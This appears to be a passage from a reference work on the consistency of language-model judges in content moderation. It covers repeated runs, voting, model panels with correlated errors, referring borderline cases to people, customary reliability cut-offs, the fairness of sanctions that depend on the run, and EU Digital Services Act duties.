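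Trained annotators may be harder for a model to match. The experts in *HateBR* reached an agreement score of 0.75 on offensive language, compared with roughly 0.6 for a single label in Reiter's study when both the model and the task design could change. The two studies used different comments, so the gap is only suggestive. Feedback can also make annotators more consistent. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators labelled posts separately and then gave each other feedback, and their agreement rose from 69% to 93% by the fourth round. Some of that rise may come from pairs settling on the same mistakes, and percent agreement overstates consistency when hate speech is rare.

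There is less evidence on repeated judgments. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert and three families of models divide Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, with the sequence of functions starting a step earlier or later. The models' sequences started at the same places from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared models' self-agreement with human evaluators on news summaries. Two of the models were highly consistent in rating coherence, but all were unreliable in rating fluency, so consistency can depend on what is being rated, even within one task.

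No published study appears to have had the same people and models judge the same conduct twice under one written rule. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) extended the noise audit to moderation software and analysed it together with human raters, so the method is available. A newspaper could have four moderators and four models rate 200 comments under its civility rule, then rate the same comments again a month later, hidden among new ones. That would be enough for a first estimate of all three kinds of noise in both the moderators and the models.

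### What differs at equal reliability

Even if that study found no difference, replacing ten moderators with one model would change how errors are distributed. With ten moderators, the decision on a comment depends partly on who is on duty, but strict and lenient moderators offset each other in the total. If they handle equal shares of the comments, the variance of their average severity is a tenth of one moderator's. A single model applies the same severity to everyone, which is fairer between users, but if it is too strict or too lenient, nothing offsets the error. The newspaper can, however, correct a model's severity in an afternoon by moving the cut-off, which is faster than retraining ten people.

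Rerunning a model to check its consistency costs almost nothing. To check a human moderator, a platform has to pay for the work twice and wait until the moderator has forgotten the first answer. Models may look less consistent than people partly because few platforms have measured how consistent their moderators are.

A moderator can explain how they understood "can't count", listen to the reader's side and change their mind. An employer can also hold them responsible for a careless decision. A model's written reasons are a poor substitute for this, and whoever chose to use the model is still responsible for its decisions. Sibony and Sunstein accept that replacing people with algorithms can violate the expectation of a fair hearing by a qualified human, even where it reduces noise. Alipour and colleagues write that disputes can help a moderation team train newer members and agree on what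 its rules mean.

Errors can also spread further when several platforms use the same model. If the moderators of three forums each wrongly remove one harmless joke in ten, independently of one another, someone who posts a harmless joke on all three has a one in a thousand chance of losing it everywhere. If all three forums use a single model that consistently removes the same one in ten, the chance is one in ten. Each forum's error rate is still 10%, so none of them could detect the change from its own figures.

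## Reducing the variance by repetition, panels and referral

### Lower temperature and a fixed configuration

The newspaper can make its verdicts more consistent at no extra cost per call by setting the temperature to 0, where the provider allows it, and keeping the same model version, prompt and settings. Two readers who post the same comment will then usually get the same verdict, though rounding differences on shared servers can still change it.

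The verdicts still depend on which prompt and model the newspaper chose, and Kishore points out that a low temperature does not change this. In Kishore's simulated data, even a setting that removed all run-to-run variance would leave about four fifths of the absolute error variance.

As Messing notes, a temperature of 0 also hides the model's uncertainty about close cases without reducing it. The newspaper can therefore seldom tell from a rerun that a comment was borderline.

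### Voting over repeated runs

The newspaper could instead run the model several times and take the majority verdict. If each of five independent runs flags an item with probability p, the majority flags it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each run flags an item with probability p = 0.8, the majority of five runs flags it with probability 0.942. Two separate votes of five runs then disagree 2 × 0.942 × 0.058 = 11% of the time, compared with 32% for two single runs. When p is 0.6, the majority flags the item with probability 0.683, and disagreement falls only from 48% to 43%. Reducing it to 11% would take about 60 runs per item. When p is 0.5, adding runs does not reduce disagreement.

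Voting therefore helps most with items that were already fairly stable. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the model flagged each of 50 posts half the time and the rest almost never. About 27 verdicts differed between two single runs, and about 25 would still differ between two majority votes of five runs each.

Five runs cost five times as much as one, but the platform can stop as soon as three agree. That takes an average of 3.6 runs when p is 0.8, and barely more than three on clear items. A platform could also rerun only the posts that the first run flagged. This adds few runs when violations are rare, but it can only clear posts, so it won't catch a violation that the first run missed.

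The majority verdict is the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yang and colleagues collected repeated votes from single models on LLMBar, a set of paired answers designed to mislead judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The Qwen3 models' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across runs, so a model that got an item wrong once nearly always got it wrong again. The MiniMax models' errors correlated at about 0.7, so voting can correct slightly more of them.

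### Spreading the calls over prompts and models

Generalizability theory can predict how reliable an average would be under a design that nobody has tried. Suppose each item gets a rating from every combination of Q prompts and M models, with R runs of each combination. Averaging divides each variance component by the number of separate conditions behind it:

relative error = V(iq)/Q + V(im)/M + V(iqm)/(QM) + V(r)/(QMR)

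absolute error = relative error + V(q)/Q + V(m)/M + V(qm)/(QM)

The letters in brackets stand for item, prompt, model and run, as before. Only the last term of the relative error contains R, so extra runs reduce only the run-to-run variance.

With Kishore's components, two prompts and two models with one run each give a relative error of

0.052/2 + 0.154/2 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4 = 0.148

The generalizability coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.148) = 0.88. The table gives Kishore's projections for several designs. The last column, the square root of the absolute error, is the typical error of an item's average on the 0–5 scale.

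| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per item | For ranking | For a cut-off | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Three calls to three different models reduce error more than five calls to one. The newspaper could not raise the coefficients above 0.80 and 0.72 by rerunning a single configuration, no matter how many times. Going from 12 calls to 60 by adding runs gains almost nothing. Even 12 calls leave some error. If scores followed a bell curve with the cut-off in the middle, about 10% of the 12-call averages would still fall on the wrong side, compared with 19% of single ratings.

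These projections depend on the components that Kishore chose, so an operator needs its own pilot study. The pilot should repeat some calls to separate run-to-run variance from the interactions, even if the final design will not repeat any. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large a benchmark needs to be, uses three runs per combination for this reason.

Messing's results from real verdicts are consistent with this. On the chatbot safety items, using three prompts and three judges, or nine calls per item, cut the standard error of the average score by 49% compared with one call per item. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut it by only 5% more, with 120 calls per item. Messing also tested individual verdicts on 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on. Averaging ratings over five prompts and three judges raised agreement with the human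 vote from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges compared the two answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

The extra calls can be cheap. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested models on hate speech and paid $0.12 per 1,000 short texts for GPT-5.6 Luna and $1.18 for GPT-6 Sol. At those prices, twelve calls per text would cost about $1.40 and $14 per 1,000 texts. Adding a long policy to the prompt or turning on written reasoning, which they had switched off, would raise the price.

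### Rotating the judges

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose using several models without collecting more ratings than a single model would give. The models take turns, so with five models the first item goes to the first model, the second to the second, and the sixth to the first again. Each model judges the same number of items, so differences in severity between models cancel exactly in the overall average and add nothing to its variance. If the operator instead picked a model at random for each of N ratings, those differences would add V(m)/N.

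Zhu and colleagues tested rotation with five models that scored three chatbots' answers to 80 questions. With five calls per question, rotation cut the variance of a chatbot's average score by about 30% to 35% compared with choosing judges at random. The gain over using one judge throughout is much larger, because the choice of judge then accounted for over 94% of the variance. A single judge could favour one chatbot over another by as much as 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Rotation cancels only the differences between the five models, so a bias that all five share stays in the average.

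Rotation suits the newspaper if it wants to know whether its readers have become ruder since last year. It is much harder to justify for deciding which comments to hide. In the earlier comparison of three models, Model X rated the second comment 2 and Model Y rated it 3, with a cut-off of 3. If the newspaper alternated between X and Y, the comment would stay up or disappear depending on whether an odd or even number of comments came before it. Each comment would still get one rating from one model, so with Kishore's components its dependability would remain 0.67.

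Human moderators also take turns, but a newspaper that rotates models already has access to all of them and could run the others on the same comment for a few cents. A reasonable compromise is to rotate the models for the first rating and send every comment near the cut-off to all of them before hiding any.

### Shared mistakes within a panel

A panel has several models judge each item and takes the majority verdict. A large panel of fairly good judges would almost always be right if their mistakes were independent, but language models tend to get the same items wrong.

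A simple formula shows how much this matters. If k judges have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k times that of one judge. With n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

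The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Methods that gave more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of this gap. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong.

The best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two similar collections the best model beat the panel. Kohli takes this as a reason to doubt panels, but operators seldom know in advance which model will be best on their own items. The average model in the test scored about 67.5%, so the panel was clearly better than a model chosen at random. People also disagreed on many of the items, which makes high accuracy hard to reach.

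More capable models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models together were worth 1.4 independent votes. On pairs that tested safety, the correlation was 0.60. The majority vote was right on 68% of those pairs, less often than the average member (71%), though the researchers counted ties as wrong.

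Adding weaker but different models helped in some cases. On the safety pairs, a panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was worth 3.1 votes, and its majority score of 71.3% was the highest of any panel tested. On the general benchmark, the three frontier models did better by themselves.

Adding a new prompt to a panel usually helps less than adding a new model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations that together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. On Hossain and colleagues' general benchmark, however, models from different families were at least as closely correlated as models from the same family, so an operator should measure the correlation on its own items.

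Panels of reworded prompts can still make an overall score more stable. Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems for businesses, reports that the same evaluation could give results 10% to 15% apart from one day to the next, and that using three judges with differently worded prompts cut the variance by at least half. It doesn't report how many individual verdicts stopped changing.

### Referring undecided items to people

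Voting and averaging turn disagreement into a single verdict, which hides that the item was difficult. The newspaper could keep that information by recording how many runs flagged a comment. With five runs, for example, it could leave up comments flagged at most once, hide those flagged four or five times, and send the rest to a moderator.

| Chance that a run flags the comment | Two single runs disagree | Two votes of five disagree | One vote hides it, another leaves it up | Sent to a moderator |
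|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 11% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% | 6% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 7% | 63% |

The last two columns describe the new rule. For a comment that the model flags 60% of the time, opposite automatic decisions are about one-seventh as common as under majority voting. The newspaper could widen the undecided band so that only unanimous votes take effect without a moderator. Opposite decisions on that comment would then fall to 0.2%, but moderators would have to review 91% of such comments, along with 5% of those that the model flags 99% of the time.

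The moderators' workload depends mostly on how many borderline posts there are. With 50 posts in 1,000 that the model flags half the time, the first version of the rule would refer about 31 posts. With 5 such posts, it would refer about 3. The moderators will disagree about some of these posts too, but they can look at the conversation and ask the author what a remark meant.

Running one configuration five times does not reveal the items on which different models consistently disagree, so the five votes should come from different models and prompts where possible. An operator that reports the share of flags as a probability should also report the number of votes. If 6 of 10 runs flag a comment, the 95% interval for the underlying probability is about 31% to 83%.

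Messing's audit offers some evidence that disagreement is a useful signal. In a test on labelling propaganda, the more the verdicts varied, the less often they matched the consensus of nine human raters (a correlation of −0.68). Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, at least for yes-or-no labels, because verdicts that split evenly must be wrong half the time. The correlation leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, so some steady verdicts were probably wrong.

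Conformal prediction gives the undecided band a statistical guarantee. It replaces a single score with a set of plausible scores. In a simple version, the newspaper would collect a few hundred comments that moderators have rated and run the model many times on each. It would then find a threshold such that, for 90% of the comments, at least that share of runs gave the moderators' rating. (The exact rule adds a small correction for sample size.)

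Suppose the threshold is 10%. A new comment gets a rating of 2 on 45% of runs, 3 on 40% and 4 on 15%, so its set is 2, 3 and 4. The set includes ratings on both sides of the newspaper's cut-off of 3, so the comment goes to a moderator. If new comments resemble the rated ones, then at least 90% of the time the set will contain the rating a moderator would have given.

Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied conformal prediction to models that scored news summaries from 1 to 5. Wider prediction sets were associated with less reliable scores (a rank correlation of 0.576). But the sets were often too wide to be useful, containing on average about 3.0 of the five possible scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency. A platform with sets as wide as those for fluency and consistency would have to refer nearly everything.

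The guarantee also holds only on average over all items. If 2.7% of posts break the rule, a system that always returned "no violation" would be right 97.3% of the time and miss every violation. A platform would therefore need to check coverage separately for violations and harmless posts, and preferably for different groups of users.

### Models built to choose between fixed answers

Some newer models, known as decision models, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so they have no written reasoning that could lead two runs to different conclusions. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with ordinary language models that graded work against checklists. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once. The Decider gave identical verdicts and probabilities in two runs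 a few minutes apart. In a small check on other material, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 71 of 82 verdicts.

When a decision model's verdicts change between runs, they should be close to the cut-off, because a small shift in probability can change a verdict only there. An operator can therefore use the probabilities to identify borderline items without rerunning the model. The ordinary models also cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

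Decision models are still sensitive to their instructions. When Paschalides and colleagues added a dataset's definition of hate speech to the prompt for six of them, between 3% and 28% of verdicts changed. These changes are not all errors, because a definition can change the rule, but agreement with the human labels fell about as often as it rose. Splitting the definition into narrower questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11.

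A cheap decision model can pass its least confident verdicts to a stronger model. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with Laya, a small open decision model, and referred the least certain 20% of texts to GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1, which averages performance on hateful and other texts, rose from 0.66 to 0.73, from 0.70 to 0.72 and from 0.73 to 0.76 on three datasets. When they sent the same share to the cheaper Luna instead, the score on the third dataset fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

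Rao and Callison-Burch found that such combinations mainly save money. Combinations that started with Jev and used inexpensive language models as the second stage were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the referral threshold was chosen in hindsight. They also examined 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. A referral rule based on confidence would have failed to refer many of these errors, and the second model would seldom have corrected them even if they had been referred.

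### Errors that no averaging removes

Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. In Kishore's simulation, the average of 12 ratings from four prompts and three models had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating, but the built-in bias towards longer answers still added 0.23 points, relative to the human raters, for every additional 9.5 words. More calls would have made the average more precise without removing this bias.

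Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs shows the same problem in judgments of real posts. Community members had labelled about 59% of the 300 posts as reclaimed uses. Kappa between the systems' verdicts and these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and it was near or below zero for almost every system on the slur reclaimed within Black communities. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, and a majority vote over any number of its runs would do the same.

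An operator could not have detected the models' errors from their repeated answers. Chance and Chang ran each system three times, and three of the general-purpose models gave essentially identical reasons every time. Different models also gave similar reasons, so a panel could have looked well-informed. The test was harsh on WildGuard, whose developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and the models are no longer current. But the errors are systematic, and if a current model made them, they would be just as hard to detect by rerunning it.

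Changing the instructions can shift a model's bias, though not always usefully. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not break the policy, the average probability of a violation it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed posts, mostly because it had become more lenient about both kinds, which also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

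A referral rule based on disagreement would not send these posts to a person, since the model returns the same wrong verdict each time. Chance and Chang suggest referring posts by category instead, and automating decisions only in categories where the meaning does not depend on who is speaking. A platform could send every post that contains one of these slurs to a moderator who knows the community, however confident the model is.

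## What reliability moderation and oversight should require

Voting, panels and referral to moderators make verdicts more stable but never perfectly stable, so an operator still has to decide how much instability it can accept. Many studies use a customary cut-off, such as a kappa of 0.61 or a reliability of 0.70. The people who proposed these cut-offs meant them for research data and test scores, and some warned against applying them everywhere.

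### Where the customary cut-offs come from

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) named the ranges of kappa that researchers still quote. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The paper calls these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offers them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, read the records of patients from both cities and chose between four diagnoses, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same diagnosis for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The published counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, so the scale rates agreement as "fair" even though the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients.

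The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.800 come from content analysis, in which researchers sort large numbers of texts into categories. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarises Klaus Krippendorff's advice as rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, accepting 0.800. It adds that researchers should be stricter if the result could affect or endanger someone's life. Krippendorff later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". He meant the cut-offs for agreement between different people who work independently, and he treats one coder's agreement with their own earlier work as weaker evidence. An alpha of 0.80 between reruns of one model is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than an alpha of 0.80 between independent coders.

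For test scores, the usual minimum for reliability is 0.70, with a citation to a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) shows that Nunnally suggested 0.70 only for the early stages of research, to save time and energy, and 0.80 for basic research. Where important decisions depend on one person's score, he set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard. Lance and colleagues found 40 articles from 2000 to 2004 that cited the book for 0.70, and only four did so for early research or for developing a new scale.

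Williamson and colleagues (2012) also proposed a threshold of 0.70, for programs that score test answers automatically. According to Kishore's report of their benchmarks, the quadratic-weighted kappa and the correlation between the program and a human rater should both be at least 0.70. The program's agreement with human raters should be no more than 0.10 below their agreement with one another, and its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of theirs. A correlation of 0.70 means that the two sets of scores share about half of their variance (0.70² = 0.49). In Kishore's simulation, the average of twelve ratings met these benchmarks despite a built-in bias towards longer answers.

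### What the cut-offs would allow

When flags are rare, kappa is roughly 1 minus the share of flags that a second run would reverse, so each kappa cut-off implies a reversal rate. The table assumes that each run flags 2.7% of posts.

| Customary cut-off | Value | Flags reversed on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial" agreement begins | 0.61 | 38% |
| Lower limit in content analysis | 0.667 | 32% |
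| Early research; automated scoring | 0.70 | 29% |
| Usual standard in content analysis | 0.80 | 19% |
| "Almost perfect" agreement begins | 0.81 | 18% |
| Nunnally's minimum for decisions about individuals | 0.90 | 10% |
| Nunnally's desirable standard | 0.95 | 5% |

A platform could truthfully call its verdicts "almost perfect" even if a second run would clear nearly one in five of the users it had banned. Reducing that reversal rate to 1% would require a kappa of 0.99.

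Nobody chose these figures with bans or disciplinary records in mind. In professional testing, a score should be more precise when the decision is serious and hard to reverse. A rougher score may do when other evidence will confirm it or someone can easily correct a mistake. Using a single number for all purposes ignores that difference.

A coefficient also depends on the mix of items and on what the operator counts as error, neither of which concerns the person judged. Kishore's design with four prompts and three models has a dependability coefficient of 0.90. If the operator declares those three models to be the standard, the coefficient rises to 0.96 and passes Nunnally's higher threshold, even though the ratings are the same.

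A reliability coefficient can be high even when scores are imprecise where precision matters most. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that tests of AI systems can be reliable overall but barely able to separate the strongest models. The newspaper's coefficient could likewise be high even if its verdicts on comments close to the cut-off were little better than chance.

*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it "misguided" to advise that a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 makes a test precise enough to measure individuals. It says researchers need to consider the standard error of measurement instead, which is the typical error in a single score, in the units of the scale.

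### A score near a cut-off

With Kishore's simulated variance components, a single rating on the scale from 0 to 5 has a standard error of 0.72 points. Averaging twelve calls spread over four prompts and three models reduces the standard error to 0.34 points. That average meets Nunnally's minimum reliability of 0.90 but is still typically wrong by about a third of a point.

An employer might use a model with the same variance components to rate how appropriately staff write to customers, and open disciplinary proceedings when a message scores below 2. If errors follow a bell curve, a score must be at least 2.33 standard errors below the cut-off for there to be less than a 1% chance that a message deserving exactly 2 would score that low.

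| Calls | Standard error | Margin needed | Highest score that supports action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.69 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.2 |

A single rating is a whole number, so only a 0 would be low enough to support proceedings. An average of 1.8 from twelve calls is below the cut-off but would still not support them.

These margins still make the model look more reliable than it is. Most messages are near the average, so an unusually low rating is often partly due to chance. If the average rating is 2.7 and scores follow a bell curve, a message with a single rating of 1 has about a 23% chance of a universe score of 2 or more. The error may also be larger than average in the middle of the scale, because scores at the bottom cannot fall any further. If many scores are at either end of a short scale, Kishore advises checking the results with a statistical model for ordered categories.

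Traffic police in many countries deal with the same problem by subtracting a few kilometres per hour from a speed camera's reading before they issue a fine. The employer could likewise act only on scores that exceed the cut-off by a fixed margin.

### The fairness argument

Statistics can show how often a sanction depends on the run but not why that is wrong. One argument for thinking it wrong has four premises:

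1. People whose cases are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same treatment.
2. Two runs on the same comment, under the same rule and instructions, are alike in every relevant respect, because they concern the same case.
3. If one run leads to a sanction and the other does not, nothing relevant explains the difference.
4. Anyone who imposes a sanction should have a relevant reason for treating this case differently from cases like it.

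It follows that a sanction that depends on the run lacks the reason it needs.

If a comment broke the newspaper's rule, the newspaper had a good reason to hide it, even if half of the runs would have missed it. The author can complain only that other people wrote the same thing and their comments stayed up. An author whose comment did not break the rule has a much stronger complaint, because the newspaper had no reason to hide it. When verdicts on a comment keep changing, the newspaper cannot tell from them whether the comment broke the rule.

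Chance can be impartial, but that makes it easier to defend for choosing which cases to review, as in a random tax audit, and does not justify using it to decide whom to ban. Schools with too many applicants sometimes draw lots, and nobody who loses can claim that the school was prejudiced. They do this because the applicants have equal claims and there are not enough places. Sanctions are not scarce in this way, and a platform can decline to ban anyone whose case is doubtful. When two defendants face equally weak evidence, a court acquits both instead of convicting one by lot.

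Human judges vary too. The crowdworkers often changed their own labels, and the federal judges disagreed by years on prison sentences. In Kishore's simulated data, even the average of three trained human raters has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.87. This variance is a fair objection to replacing the model with a single moderator, but it doesn't supply the missing reason for a sanction, which is arbitrary whether it comes from a model or a person. A model's operator also has less excuse, because it can check for a fraction of a cent whether a second run gives the same judgment.

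Appeals, the remaining common answer to run-to-run variance, correct only some of its effects. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people, 100 of whom a second run would have cleared. If one in five of those 100 appeals and every appeal succeeds, 20 people get their accounts back and 80 do not. People who lack the time, language or confidence to complain are likely to be among the 80. Appeals also have to involve more than rerunning the model. If a model flags a post on 80% of runs and the platform answers each appeal with another run, a user who can appeal four times has a 59% chance of at least one favourable verdict, whether or not the post broke the rule. An appeal to a person who can look at more evidence is a real remedy, but mostly for decisions that can still be reversed.

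Creel and Hellman (2022) question the premise of this argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They hold that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong anyone, and that the serious wrong occurs when many institutions use the same arbitrary system and exclude the same people everywhere. That is a good reason not to make too much of one hidden comment on a gardening forum. It carries less weight when an employer or a dominant platform makes the decision, since someone can then lose a job or an audience over a single verdict. Their view also counts against treating temperature 0 as a solution, since a commenter can then receive the same mistaken verdict on every forum that uses the same configuration.

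### Equally good models that disagree

The fairness argument is strongest for reruns, but verdicts also depend on which prompt and model the operator happened to choose. A related problem is model multiplicity, in which several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Two models that each get 95% of yes-or-no cases right can disagree on up to 10% of them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposed that developers measure and report how many people would receive a different prediction from a competing model of similar accuracy.

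Xie and Alanwar connect this literature to language models that judge comments. They cite Gomez and colleagues (2024), who traced arbitrary moderation decisions to randomness in training. Cooper and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that a system should decline to decide a case when retrained versions of the same model disagree about it too often. This is similar to sending undecided comments to a moderator.

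An operator that chooses one model for good reasons and uses it for everyone treats identical comments alike, so it does not violate the premise about like cases. But if an equally good model would have cleared the person, they are being sanctioned partly because of which model the operator bought. That may be tolerable when the sanction is hiding a comment, but before a ban or a dismissal, the verdict should be the same under any other prompt or model the operator would have accepted.

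### Requirements for four uses

The levels in the table below are this reference's own proposals, and no law or study sets them. They are based on how much harm an unstable verdict does in each use and how easily someone can undo it.

| Use | Measure | Proposed level | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Standard error of the total, counting prompts and models as well as runs | Report a change only if it exceeds two standard errors | One configuration for both periods, and a sample that people have labelled |
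| Ordering a review queue | Generalizability coefficient | At least 0.70 | A limit on waiting time, and random checks of low-ranked items |
| Hiding a comment | Reversal rate of the whole procedure | At most 5% | Notice, a reason and prompt review by a person |
| Bans, discipline or referral to authorities | Reversal rate across runs, prompts and models | Below 1%, with 95% confidence | A person decides on all the evidence |

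In aggregate statistics, changes between runs largely cancel out, but differences in severity do not. In the tweets that Reiter and colleagues studied, task design alone made the share labelled offensive vary with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. If the newspaper measured incivility with one task design last year and another this year, the standard error of the change from that source alone would be 5.6 × √2, or about 8 points. A rise of less than 16 points would then be weak evidence that incivility had increased. Using the same configuration in both years removes most of this error.

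In a review queue, a person still reads each item, so putting an item in the wrong place only wastes time. Nunnally accepted a reliability of 0.70 for a similar situation, so a single call in Kishore's data, at 0.74, would be good enough. This assumes that staff eventually reach the end of the queue. If a team has time for only the top 300 items, giving an item a low score is in effect deciding not to review it. The team should also measure how many of the top 300 would change on another run or with another model, and read some of the items below the cutoff.

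Hiding a comment can be undone, but it still does harm because most readers will have moved on by the time the comment reappears. In the running example of 1,000 posts, a single run flags 27, and a second run would clear 7 of them. A reversal rate of 5% would cut that 7 to about 1, which a moderator can handle through complaints.

Whether the newspaper can achieve a 5% reversal rate depends on how many of its comments are borderline. Suppose it hides a comment when at least four of five runs flag it and sends it to a moderator when two or three do. If, of 1,000 comments, 25 are clear violations flagged on 99% of runs, 5 are flagged on half of runs, and the other 970 are each flagged on one run in a thousand, the rule hides about 26. A second set of five runs would fail to hide about 3% of those, compared with about 9% for single runs. If there are instead no clear violations and 50 comments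 flagged on half of runs, the rule hides about 9, and a second set of runs would fail to hide 81% of them. In that case the newspaper should leave hiding to moderators until it has a clearer rule or a better model.

Bans, discipline and referrals need a stricter level because they are hard to undo. Someone who wins back an account after two months has still lost the use of it for that time, and an employee who is cleared may still have a damaged reputation. Even at 1%, a platform that bans 10,000 accounts a year would ban up to 100 people whom a second verdict would have cleared. The model's verdict should therefore only open a case. A person should then read the conduct and its context before seeing the verdict, since it is easy to agree with a conclusion one has already seen. If the model returns a score, the score should also clear the cut-off by the margin described above.

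Xie and Alanwar show that, when the variation is already small, averaging scores over M independent batches divides the number of changed decisions by only about the square root of M. At that rate, reducing reversals from 10% to 1% would take about 100 calls per item, which would usually cost more than writing a clearer rule or referring more cases.

Urgent threats should be an exception to any requirement that several models agree. If a post suggests that someone is about to be killed, a single flag should be enough for a platform to alert a member of staff, provided that this person, and not the model, decides whether to call the police.

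### How many flagged items a test needs

A platform that sees no reversals in 20 flagged posts has not shown that its reversal rate is below 1%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no reversals in n independent posts is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the reversal rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no reversals in n flagged posts is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. The platform therefore needs about 300 flagged posts with no reversals to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If it allows for some reversals, it needs more posts.

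| Reversals found | Posts needed to show less than 1% | Posts needed to show less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |

Even a good system can easily fail this test. If its true reversal rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of producing no reversals in 299 posts. The operator should plan for a larger sample and fix its size in advance, because adding posts until the result looks good makes a pass more likely than it should be.

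If the model flags 2.7% of posts, the platform has to check about 11,000 posts to find 299 flags. At the price Paschalides and colleagues paid for short texts with GPT-5.6 Luna, that would cost less than two dollars, though a long policy in the prompt would raise the cost. ATLAS.ti's rule of thumb is to use a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. When two runs each flag 2.7% of posts, that takes about 6,900 posts.

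The 299 posts should come from different people and conversations. Running 30 posts ten times each would produce 300 verdicts, but they would mostly show how the model handles those 30 posts. For the strictest use, each post should be judged again both in a rerun and with another acceptable prompt or model. A platform that operates in several languages needs a separate sample for each, because a low reversal rate in English is weak evidence of a low rate in Maltese.

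### What official texts require

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 15 requires providers that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms have to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Under Article 17, a provider that removes content or suspends an account has to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform free of charge. Qualified staff have to supervise decisions on these complaints, so the platform cannot make them by automated means alone.

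The Act sets no maximum error rate, and an error rate does not measure the reversal rate. A platform could compare one run with a moderator's labels and publish the result without learning that a second run would have flagged different posts. Smaller companies are exempt from some of these duties. Under the Act's recitals, a newspaper's comments section may be too minor a feature to count as an online platform, so the newspaper in the running example might have no legal duty to run a complaints system.

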